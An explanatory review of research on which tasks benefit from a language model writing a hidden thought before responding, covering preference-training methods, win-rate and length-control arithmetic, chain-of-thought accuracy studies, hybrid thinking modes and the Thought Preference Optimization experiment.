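# Which tasks gain from thinking before responding under preference-based training

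## Thinking before responding and how preferences judge it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In recent years, developers have trained many of these models to write a thought before the response. The model may use the thought to plan, draft, calculate or correct itself, and the user sees only the response. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early commercial example. Such a thought is a form of chain of thought, the general name for reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, whether or not the user can see it.

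Much of these models' training has used mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer against a known solution or a test. Researchers call a reward based on such a check a verifiable reward. Most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a birthday poem, a meal plan or advice about a landlord, has no such check. For these requests, developers use preference, meaning which of two responses a person would rather have. Whether a hidden thought improves responses by that standard, and for which requests, is a separate question from whether it helps with algebra.

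### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a mark on the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual way of turning such pairs into numbers, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has an underlying score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

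> P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these predictions, so we can't tell from comparisons within prompts whether a poem with a score of 5 is better than a tax explanation with a score of 4. To find out where thinking helps, we have to compare two responses to the same prompt.

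A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Its developers train it by maximum likelihood on the marked pairs, so that the preferred response tends to get the higher number. It can then score responses that no person has read.

Three training methods build on this.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the language model write responses, scores them with the reward model, and shifts the language model towards what scored well. It usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from.
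- Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair and lowers that of the other, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, and pushes hardest on pairs that the current model ranks the wrong way round.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs, scores them all, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Outputs above the average become more likely and the others less. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs an additional model to estimate how good an output ought to be. Doing without it saves memory, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, though GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt.

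### Where the thought enters the objective

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write down what changes when a model thinks first. Let π be the language model in training, E the average over prompts and samples, and z the thought. Leaving out the drift penalty, the two objectives are:

> Direct: maximise E[ r(x, y) ], with y sampled from π(y | x)
>
> With a thought: maximise E[ r(x, y) ], with z sampled from π(z | x), then y from π(y | x, z)

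The model samples a thought z before responding, but the reward scores only the response, so a thought affects the reward only through the response it leads to. Basic GRPO gives every token of an output the same credit, so training makes a muddled thought more likely when a good response follows it, and a careful thought less likely when a clumsy response follows. Training therefore reinforces useful habits of thinking only on average, over many samples.

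Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking LLMs*, give two reasons for not scoring the thoughts along with the response. No existing judge can evaluate thoughts, since human thoughts are hard to collect, and the response is what the user wants. Bhaskar and colleagues tested scoring both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the reward model scored thoughts and responses together, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. Their reward model had learned from preferences over responses, so the drop may reflect its inability to judge thoughts more than any general drawback of supervising them.

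### Reasons to expect a gain, and to doubt one

A model uses the same amount of computation for each token, so one that responds at once has a fixed amount available before the first word, whether the request is for a synonym or a wedding speech. Writing a thought first increases that amount, as Wu and colleagues point out, and every later token can draw on what the thought contains.

Planning is a more specific version of the same idea. A model that writes a story directly cannot plant a clue in the opening paragraph once it has reached the ending. Thinking beforehand lets it plan the structure and characters, or just work out what the user wants. When asked for a poem in the style of Neruda, one of Wu and colleagues' trained models noted his sensuality, political themes and streak of mysticism before writing the poem.

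Thinking may also help with requests that have several requirements, since the model can list them and check its plan against the list. Bhaskar and colleagues had a second language model compare thoughts from before and after training. The trained model more often began by listing constraints and subtopics, and more often revised earlier parts of its plan. This is decent evidence of how the thoughts changed, but weaker evidence that listing improved the responses, because the comparison did not vary that habit on its own.

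Many requests, however, give a model nothing to work out. When a user asked which breed of dog is smallest, another of Wu and colleagues' models drafted an answer naming the Chihuahua, wrote a few sentences questioning it, and then named the Chihuahua in its response. And if a model never learned a fact, thinking longer is unlikely to produce it.

The judge may also fail to reward a real improvement. IFEval is a test of 541 simple requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, GRPO training lowered one Llama model's IFEval score from 50.5 to 36.8 without thinking and from 56.0 to 36.4 with thinking. They blame the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether a response obeys such instructions. This seems plausible, because if a draft with commas and a draft without them get the same score, training doesn't favour the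 second, even if the model carefully checked for commas while thinking.

### How to read a win rate

Evaluations mostly report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge (a person or a language model) prefers one system's response to another's. Suppose that thinking improves 30% of a model's responses and leaves the other 70% exactly as good as before. On the improved ones the judge picks the better response 80% of the time. On the rest it can only guess. The win rate for thinking is then

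> 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.24 + 0.35 = 0.59

or 59%. It would be a mistake to conclude that thinking improved 59% of responses, or that it made 41% worse; in this example it made none worse.

The 59% win rate also doesn't show how many responses thinking improved. A perfect judge would produce that rate if thinking improved only 18% of responses, while a poor judge, right 60% of the time, would produce it if thinking improved 90% of them. The average can hide harm too. If thinking also spoiled 10% of responses, and the judge spotted the damage 80% of the time, the win rate would still be 56%. So a modest win rate can come from a large gain on a few kinds of request, a slight gain on nearly all of them, or a mixture of gains and losses, and only a breakdown by kind of request can distinguish these cases.

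Breaking results down by task makes each win rate less precise because it is based on fewer comparisons. The 95% margin of error around a win rate of 59% is about 7 points either way with 200 comparisons and a little over 3 with 805.

Many published figures instead compare each system with a common reference, not directly with the other system. If one system wins 52% of its comparisons with the reference and the other wins 48%, the 4-point gap is not a head-to-head result. Under a Bradley-Terry model with a single score per system, the stronger system would win about 54% of direct comparisons.

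### Length control and three chat benchmarks

Judges tend to favour longer responses, so a thinking model could win simply by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the results with its ordinary responses. The win rate was 22.9% for the concise version and 64.3% for the detailed one.

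Their remedy is a regression. It predicts the judge's choice from three terms: which model wrote the response, how much longer it is than the reference response, and how hard the instruction is. The length term flattens out, so that a further hundred words count for less and less. Setting that term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the judge would have preferred had both responses been equally long. For GPT-4 Turbo the swing shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Agreement with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models, also improved: the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. (For human votes there is a broader correction known as style control, which covers formatting too.)

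The correction has limits that matter for thinking models. It needs both long and short responses from each model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the benchmark does not check for this, so the estimate can be wrong for a model whose responses vary little in length. It also treats the effect of length as a bias to remove. If planning leads a model to cover part of the request it would otherwise have forgotten, the response gets longer because it got better, and the regression may remove some of that gain.

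Three benchmarks of this type recur in the research on thinking:

- AlpacaEval 2 puts 805 user instructions to a model and reports a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.
- Arena-Hard does much the same with harder requests from real users, 500 of them in its second version, with a good deal of mathematics and code among them.
- WildBench uses 1,024 real prompts and a rubric for each, and grades every response from −100 (much worse than a reference response from GPT-4) to 100 (much better) in steps of 50.

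A WildBench score is thus an average grade, not a win rate. It would rise 5 points if one response in ten moved up a single step.

The judge in all three is a language model. The correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that the judge can rank 38 systems, some far stronger than others. It is much weaker evidence that the judge can reliably detect a difference of 4 points between two versions of the same model, or that it shares people's taste in poems.

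### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

The simplest way to test thinking is to instruct an ordinary model to think before it responds, but this lowered scores in two studies. When Bhaskar and colleagues tried it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped from 42.0% to 21.8% and its WildBench score from 16.3 to −14.5. Wu and colleagues saw a smaller model fall from 24.9% to 17.3% on AlpacaEval 2, which they attributed to its developers having tuned it heavily for direct responses. These experiments measure the effect of adding the instruction to an existing model, and they show little about what thinking could do after training. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model to think, using Thought Preference Optimization, its win rate reached 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for an equally trained model without thoughts.

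That last pair of numbers is a matched comparison. The experimenter trains two copies of a model with the same data, reward and method, one with a thought before the response and one without, called the direct baseline. This design comes closest to isolating the effect of learning to think, though only for the model, prompts and reward model used. The thinking copy still uses more computation on each request, so the comparison does not show that thinking beats other uses of the same computation, such as sampling several responses and keeping the best. The direct baseline can also reason step by step in its visible response, as Wu and colleagues note of theirs, so the experiment tests the effect of a separate, hidden thought rather than of reasoning in general.

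Comparisons between different models can help someone choose a product, but they can't isolate the effect of thinking, because the models also differ in training data, reward and much else. Two comparisons from the same set of experiments support opposite conclusions. Bhaskar and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter thinking model scored 50.4 on WildBench, ahead of GPT-4o at 46.2. But a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason scored −10.2, behind Meta's ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at −7.0.

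Hybrid models can run with thinking on or off using the same weights. Comparing the two settings is the right test for a user deciding which to use, but it does not cleanly compare thinking with no thinking, because the model may still reason in its response when thinking is off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking disabled still wrote out explicit inference in 99.9% of its responses to questions without answer options. Strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time across five models and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Those questions had definite answers, and the figure for letters or stories may be quite different. A small gap between "on" and "off" could therefore mean that thinking adds little or that the model reasoned in both settings.

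Further training can blur the two settings even more. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the hybrid model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its thinking switched off. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, while the average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and became full of second thoughts. Restoring the original values of the small part of the model's internal activations that separates its two modes removed 75% of the improvement. The model had largely gone back to thinking, but in its visible response. They used a verifiable reward, and a reward model trained on preferences might encourage this less strongly. But anyone who starts a matched comparison from a hybrid model has to check whether the direct baseline has learned to think in its response.

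## Accuracy studies of chain of thought across task types

The first studies of where thinking helps measured accuracy. Researchers gave a model questions with known answers, once telling it to reason step by step and once telling it to answer immediately, and counted the correct answers. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled such comparisons from 110 papers and added their own on 20 datasets. They found that chain of thought helped a great deal with mathematics and formal logic, and very little with most other tasks.

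### Pooling 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing, and found 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. They sorted these by hand and kept the 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct prompt on the same model and dataset. These papers gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper had tried several prompts of either type, they used the best one of that type.

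The study excluded models fine-tuned for chain of thought and results on scales other than 0 to 100, such as ratings from 1 to 5. Both choices make sense for a study of prompting, but they mean that the pooled results include no models trained to think and few ratings of quality.

Sprague and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 categories by description, without looking at the results. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across those three categories together, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9. Across all the other categories, which included reading comprehension, text classification, translation and dialogue, it rose from 56.1 to 56.8. They do not count that 0.7-point gain as a success, because chain of thought also uses more computation.

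Some tasks outside the top three categories did show large gains, but many of these contained logic or counting under another name. One set of navigation questions, for example, requires the model to count steps to work out where a walker ends up. A few cases don't fit this explanation. One paper reported a large improvement at evaluating dialogue, though its dataset was proprietary, and papers on scoring essays found no improvement. (Scoring an essay is of course a different task from writing one.)

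### Twenty datasets and fourteen models

For their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues used 14 models, from small open ones such as Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They checked that the direct prompts really did produce an answer almost at once, while the chain-of-thought prompts typically produced several hundred characters of reasoning first. The average accuracies were:

| Kind of question | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
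|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as working out the culprit in a short murder mystery. The average gain was 2 points, but results differed widely between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest scores in this category, each gained about 8 points, while Qwen 2 7B lost 5. On the murder mysteries alone, GPT-4o rose from 70.8% to 87.6%. If stronger models generally gain more from reasoning on such questions, the averages from 2024 understate what current models would gain, although two models are weak evidence for a trend.

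Sprague and colleagues also tested which gains outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning were statistically significant. They compared 14 models on 13 datasets, and 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests. Of these, 26 were on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, or its harder successor MMLU Pro. Another 10 were on StrategyQA, whose creators designed its questions to need several steps.

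### The equals sign

MMLU covers so many subjects that it is hard to tell from an average gain where chain of thought helps. Sprague and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict, from the words in a question and in the model's reasoning, when chain of thought would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The classifier led them to a single feature that predicted this just as well, which was whether the question or the reasoning contained an equals sign.

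Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's MMLU accuracy by 4.2 points. Questions with an equals sign made up only 10.3% of the total but contributed 2.4 of those points, and the other questions contributed 1.8. Dividing each contribution by its share of questions gives a gain of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on those without.

In their introduction, Sprague and colleagues write that questions involving an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought on MMLU. In their detailed results, however, the share ranges from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. On MMLU Pro, where roughly two in five questions involve an equals sign, the share ranges from 51% to 98%, with a median of 89%. For most models, then, the gain on MMLU Pro came almost entirely from calculation, while a typical model got more than a third of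 its small gain on MMLU from other questions.

The equals sign is also of limited use for predicting when chain of thought will help, because it may appear only in the model's reasoning and not in the question. It identifies problems that the model solved by calculating, and nobody can be certain beforehand which those will be. For questions with no equals sign in either place, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that indicated when chain of thought would help.

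### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues split problem-solving into two stages to explain why chain of thought helped so much more with calculation than with common sense. Planning turns the question into a formal specification, such as a short Python program or a set of logical formulas. Execution works through the specification to reach an answer. Suppose Courtney counted 48 people and Kelly objects that this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

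"To CoT or not to CoT?" compared five ways of solving school mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Two were direct answering and chain of thought. In the other three, the model first wrote a formal plan, then gave the answer immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed the plan to an external program (a Python interpreter for mathematics and a theorem prover for logic). One of the mathematics datasets replaced the numbers in familiar problems with larger ones, in case the models had seen the originals in training.

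On many datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the improvement over direct answers, and the models also needed to write out the intermediate steps. The external program did even better in most settings, although some models often wrote plans that it could not run. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "poor (but universal)" substitute for such a program.

A good explanation for the weak effect of a plan alone on word problems is that a model that plans a calculation and then guesses the total hasn't done the calculation. This explanation doesn't apply to essays, because a model that writes the essay after planning it has carried out the plan. The result for word problems therefore doesn't imply that a plan adds little to an essay.

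Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, found the same divide in a preregistered study of three models. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by no more than 4.6 points on MMLU and a set of school science questions. Kurtulush argues that a model can perform only a limited number of dependent steps in a single pass, and that writing the steps down gets round this limit but is redundant when one pass is enough. Accuracy on the science questions reached 95% without chain of thought, but Kurtulush concedes that the models may have seen these questions in training and so could have recalled the answers without reasoning, however hard the questions were.

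### Hybrid models with thinking on and off

None of the 14 models Sprague and colleagues tested was a thinking model. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models, many of them thinking models. The 33 included five hybrid models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which they ran with thinking on and off.

Aggarwal and colleagues' benchmark has an easy part and a hard part. For the easy part, a language model wrote short factual questions and their answers in 72 subjects, from hydraulic engineering to musicology. A typical question is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. The same model then answered each question eight more times, and Aggarwal and colleagues kept the question only if all eight answers matched the original. This left 1,327 questions, to which they added 133 easy mathematics problems. The hard part consists of competition mathematics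 and 11 kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a maze. They kept a kind of puzzle only if a small model with thinking did clearly better on it than a much larger model without thinking.

On the puzzles in the hard part, thinking raised accuracy from 14.0% to 52.4% for Qwen3-14B and from 32.1% to 58.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Aggarwal and colleagues had chosen these puzzles because thinking helped with them, so the figures show how large the gain can be but not how often it occurs.

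On the general questions in the easy part, thinking changed accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Multiple choice | Number | Word or phrase | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.2 | +4.5 | +4.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.8 | +2.3 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | +1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | −1.1 | +1.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

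Thinking improved the smallest model's accuracy on every type of answer and barely changed that of the larger ones. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that there is limited evidence that thinking significantly harms accuracy in these models. However, accuracy also had very little room to improve. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B already answered 95.9% of the easy part correctly, as expected after a filter removed every question with inconsistent answers.

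The amount of thinking often depended on superficial features of a question. Models wrote much longer thoughts when the answer was a number, even for simple factual questions. The extra length did not significantly improve accuracy in four of the five Qwen3 models. Adding irrelevant options to a multiple-choice question lengthened the thought by about 42 tokens per option.

Models thought for longer about engineering and economics than about history. Aggarwal and colleagues compared the length of thoughts in different subjects with the gain in accuracy over non-thinking counterparts, and found a Spearman correlation (a measure of how well two rankings agree, from −1 to 1) of 0.29, which was not significant (p = 0.33). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A correlation of 0.29 with that p-value implies only about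 13 data points, so they presumably grouped the 72 subjects, and with 13 points a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant. The correlation also compares subjects, so it can't show whether a longer thought would have helped with any particular question.

### How much to trust the off switch

Aggarwal and colleagues warn that training a hybrid model to think may have weakened it when thinking is off. They compared Qwen3 hybrid models with older Qwen2.5 models, which have no thinking mode. On questions with a numerical answer, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B with thinking off scored between 2 and 3 points below Qwen2.5-72B. If hybrid training caused that gap, part of the apparent gain from turning thinking on is only a recovery of performance lost in training.

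The evidence for this is slight. The drop appeared on one type of answer, and the Qwen3 models also differ from their predecessors in training data and size. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B matched the older 7-billion-parameter model on numerical questions and beat it by 1.2 points on average. But the possibility is serious enough that comparisons of thinking on and off should include an ordinary model of similar strength wherever one exists.

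Lei and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that models still reason in some responses with thinking off, which causes an error in the opposite direction. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens and 63% accuracy on competition mathematics with thinking on. With thinking off, it still averaged 4,062 tokens and got 24% right. Nobody has shown which of the two errors is larger on everyday requests, so a gap of a point or two between the settings in either direction means very little.

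### Comparisons from 2026

More recent studies test newer models but cover fewer kinds of task. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still cites Sprague and colleagues' work as the large meta-analysis of when chain of thought helps.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ordinary chat models on six benchmarks, several of which include images. The thinking models were more accurate on four, partly because they recovered from mistakes. On tasks with a lot of step-by-step computation, they reached the right answer after an error two to three times as often as the ordinary models. When a response contained no detected error, both types were right at least 96% of the time, so thinking could improve accuracy very little in those cases.

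On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions in everyday language, the ordinary models were more accurate and recovered from errors more often. The paper attributes this to the test relying more on pattern recognition than on computation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Sprague and colleagues' results, in which logical reasoning was among the three categories that gained most. The results may differ because of the models or the questions, but they suggest that a label such as "logic" is too broad to predict whether thinking will help.

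Even in hybrid models from 2026, the benefit of thinking varies by task. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B on operations with individual letters. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma on tasks it could already do nearly perfectly, and it lowered Qwen's accuracy at recognising palindromes.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests how far models trust a source of information, which is closer to what people ask of a chatbot. Four hybrid models, three of them versions of Claude 4.5, trusted a source with specious numbers about as much as one with a plausible method, whether thinking was on or off. Extra reasoning could in principle have corrected this judgement but did not. This is a single weakness, though, and thinking might well improve other aspects of handling sources.

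### From accuracy to preference

The accuracy studies do not show that a hidden thought adds little to letters, advice or stories, because their direct baseline differs from a direct response in a chat. In Sprague and colleagues' experiments, a model that answered directly had to give its answer within a few words. A model that responds directly to a request for advice may write 500 words, and it can reason as it writes. The very large gains in mathematics are therefore greater than what a separate thought would add to a long response.

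Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on BiGGen Bench, a set of open-ended requests that includes some planning and mathematics. They told each model either to respond directly or to write a plan first, and showed only the response to a judge (GPT-4o mini), which scored it from 1 to 5. The plan is very close to a hidden thought, except that nobody had trained the models to write one. With a plan, the average share of responses scoring at least 4 rose from 71.5% to 72.3%. Nine models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 79.3% to 91.4%, while Qwen 2 7B fell from 69.9% to 46.2%. Without Qwen 2 7B, the average gain would have been 2.7 points.

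Sprague and colleagues suggest that planning may not be enough to bring out a model's ability to reason. The models may also have already been reasoning in their direct responses, leaving less for a plan to add. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Its measure is also crude, because a plan that raised a response from 4 to 5, or from 2 to 3, would not have changed the result.

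Accuracy and preference also differ in what counts as a better response. One of Aggarwal and colleagues' questions was which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. After a long, circular thought, a model answered that it was the stratosphere and explained that this contains the ozone layer, which absorbs the rays. The benchmark counted this as wrong because the expected answer was the ozone layer, but most people asking the question would probably have been satisfied with the response. Conversely, two correct responses get the same accuracy score even if they differ greatly in clarity, tone and relevance.

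We can estimate how far accuracy alone would move a win rate. Suppose a judge always recognises a correct answer, cares about nothing else, and chooses at random when both responses are right or both are wrong. Let a be the share of requests on which only the thinking model is right, and b the share on which only the direct model is right. Then

> win rate = a + (1 − a − b) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2

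and a − b is simply the gain in accuracy. The 27.6-point gain on mathematical questions would produce a win rate of about 64%. The 4.2 points on knowledge questions would produce 52%, and the 0.7 points across the non-symbolic categories in the pooled papers would produce 50.4%, which no ordinary evaluation could distinguish from chance.

Wu and colleagues' trained thinking model led its direct baseline by about 4 points on AlpacaEval 2, equivalent to winning about 54% of direct comparisons between the two. Accuracy alone could explain this lead only if thinking raised accuracy by about 8 points, which is more than chain-of-thought prompting achieved on average in any of the knowledge, commonsense or soft reasoning categories. Some of the lead may come from mathematical requests in the benchmark. If the model also leads on the other requests, then either training made its thoughts more useful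 than prompted ones, or the thoughts improved qualities of the response that accuracy tests do not measure.

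## Thought Preference Optimization: an experiment across twenty kinds of instruction

Wu and colleagues accepted that prompting a model to reason helps little outside mathematics and logic, but suspected that training would change this. They expected that once a model had learned to think, it would do better on any sufficiently complex request, including creative writing. To test this, they built Thought Preference Optimization, a method that uses no examples of good thoughts.

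### The training procedure

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. To get some thoughts to begin with, Wu and colleagues tried two prompts:

- The generic prompt tells the model that it can write down its thought process before responding, and leaves the content of the thought open.
- The specific prompt requires the model to write a draft response, evaluate the draft, and then write a final response.

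Both prompts also tell the model to put a fixed phrase or marker before the response, so that a simple program can remove the thought. Generic thoughts are short. When a user asked which soil suits a cactus, one trained model noted that cacti come from dry regions, that the soil has to suit those conditions, and that acidity matters. The response covered all of this, but the model contradicted itself on acidity even though it had planned to cover the topic. It recommended neutral to slightly alkaline soil in a heading and slightly acidic to neutral soil in the sentence below.

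Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes eight outputs for each of 5,000 instructions, and every output contains a thought and a response.
2. A program removes the thoughts, and a judge scores the responses.
3. For each instruction, the program picks the responses with the highest and lowest scores and puts their thoughts back.
4. DPO trains the model on the two complete outputs, thoughts included.

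The next round starts from the newly trained model and uses 5,000 new instructions. Wu and colleagues ran up to four rounds and did not reuse outputs from earlier rounds because they assumed those outputs were worse. They also used outputs in the wrong format as rejected examples. When a model broke the format during evaluation, they sampled again, so the published scores include some second attempts.

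The experiment compared two judges for the training. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scores one response at a time. The Self-Taught Evaluator (STE), based on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compares two responses and writes out its reasoning before choosing one. STE compared every pair among the eight responses in both orders, for 56 comparisons per instruction, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the results gave each response a score.

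The direct baseline went through the same rounds without a thought prompt.

### Length control during training

Without a correction for length, repeated rounds of this training would make the responses longer and longer. Wu and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores before choosing the best and worst responses. Let s be a response's score, l its length, and N a function that subtracts the average over all responses to the same instruction and divides by their standard deviation. The adjusted score is

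> N(s) − ρ N(l), where N(l) = (l − mean) / standard deviation

ρ sets the strength of the length penalty, and they usually kept it between 0 and 0.5. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a response scores 1.2 standard deviations above average but is one standard deviation longer than average. Its adjusted score is 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. A response of average length that scores 0.9 is not penalized, so it now ranks higher. They chose the smallest ρ for which the preferred responses were on average no longer than the rejected ones. Without the penalty, the direct baseline's responses grew about 15% longer in one round.

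After one round of training, the thinking models wrote much shorter responses than the direct baseline, averaging 1,638 characters with the generic prompt and 1,431 with the specific prompt, compared with 2,787 for the baseline. Padding is therefore unlikely to explain any preference for the thinking models. Thinking also required little or no extra text overall. The thought and response together averaged 2,244 characters with the generic prompt, which is less than the direct response alone, and 3,044 with the specific prompt, about 9% more.

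### When thinking overtook direct responding

The trained thinking model beat the direct baseline by about 4 points on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, the best thinking model reached 37.3% and the best direct baseline 33.0%. Most of the improvement came from the training and not from the thoughts, since the direct baseline gained 23.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 without thinking.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with both judges and two sets of instructions. One set was synthetic, written by Llama-2-70B-Chat, and the other was UltraFeedback, a curated collection that includes instructions from people. The table shows how many points the thinking model was ahead of or behind the direct baseline after each round.

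| Benchmark | Judge, instructions, prompt | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | STE, synthetic, generic | −7.6 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +4.0 | +4.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | ArmoRM, synthetic, generic | −7.6 | −1.5 | +0.9 | +4.1 | +3.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | ArmoRM, UltraFeedback, generic | −7.6 | −4.8 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | ArmoRM, UltraFeedback, specific | −8.5 | −6.6 | +3.8 | +7.3 | +2.4 |
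| Arena-Hard | STE, synthetic, generic | −6.5 | −5.6 | −1.9 | −5.9 | −8.9 |
| Arena-Hard | ArmoRM, synthetic, generic | −6.5 | −1.4 | −0.4 | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| Arena-Hard | ArmoRM, UltraFeedback, generic | −6.5 | −2.7 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Arena-Hard | ArmoRM, UltraFeedback, specific | −8.2 | −3.3 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +5.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, thinking starts well behind responding directly, roughly catches up in the second round of training, and leads in the third and fourth. This holds for every judge, set of instructions and prompt tested. If training had stopped after one round, thinking would have appeared to make responses worse.

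The results on Arena-Hard are much less favourable. After four rounds, the thinking model led in only one of the four setups, with the specific prompt. In the setup with STE, it fell further behind after the second round and finished 8.9 points down. Wu and colleagues write that Arena-Hard shows a similar trend to AlpacaEval, but this is true only of the setup they used for their main results.

Length may explain part of the difference between the benchmarks. Only the AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, so shorter responses would be at a disadvantage on Arena-Hard. By the fourth round, models trained with the specific prompt wrote longer responses than models trained with the generic one, which fits their better Arena-Hard result. But Arena-Hard's requests are also harder, and a draft with an evaluation may be more useful for them than a few lines of notes.

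The headline figures also compare each model's best round, which was the third for the thinking model (52.5%) and the fourth for the direct baseline (48.4%). In same-round comparisons, the thinking model leads by 7.3 points after three rounds and 2.4 after four. Picking the highest score somewhat favours thinking, because there were two thought prompts but only one direct baseline.

None of these leads is decisive alone. Each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 3 to 4 points, and the difference between two win rates is usually less certain than either one, although using the same prompts for both models reduces the uncertainty somewhat. All eight AlpacaEval 2 leads in the last two rounds were positive, which is better evidence. But they aren't eight independent tests, because each fourth-round model continues from a third-round one and two of the setups share a direct baseline.

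### The breakdown by category

To find out which instructions benefited, Wu and colleagues had a larger Llama model propose 20 categories from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sorted UltraFeedback instructions that they had not used in training until each category had 200. GPT-4 compared the response of the thinking model, trained with the specific prompt, to that of the direct baseline. The thinking model scored 1 if its response was judged much better, 0.75 if slightly better, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 if slightly worse and 0 if much worse, and its win rate was the average of these scores. A win rate of 56% could therefore mean that GPT-4 slightly preferred the thinking model on 62% of instructions and the direct baseline on the other 38%.

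Research and analysis gained the most, followed by language and translation, marketing and sales, mathematics, personal development, and health. Creative writing came last, just below game development and business. All 20 win rates were between 48% and 58%, so any category that lost was less than 2 points below 50%.

For a simple win-or-lose verdict, the 95% margin of error with 200 comparisons is

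> 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 points. A category would need a win rate of at least 57% to clear this margin, so the leading categories were at best on the edge of it. The graded verdicts make the real margin smaller. If GPT-4 had called every difference slight, it would be only 3.5 points, and several of the leading categories would clear it. But when we test 20 categories, one is likely to look significant by chance, and the standard correction for this widens the margin by about half, to between 5 and 11 points. Under the stricter assumption, no category survives. Under the more generous one, a category needs slightly over 55%, which only the leaders could have reached.

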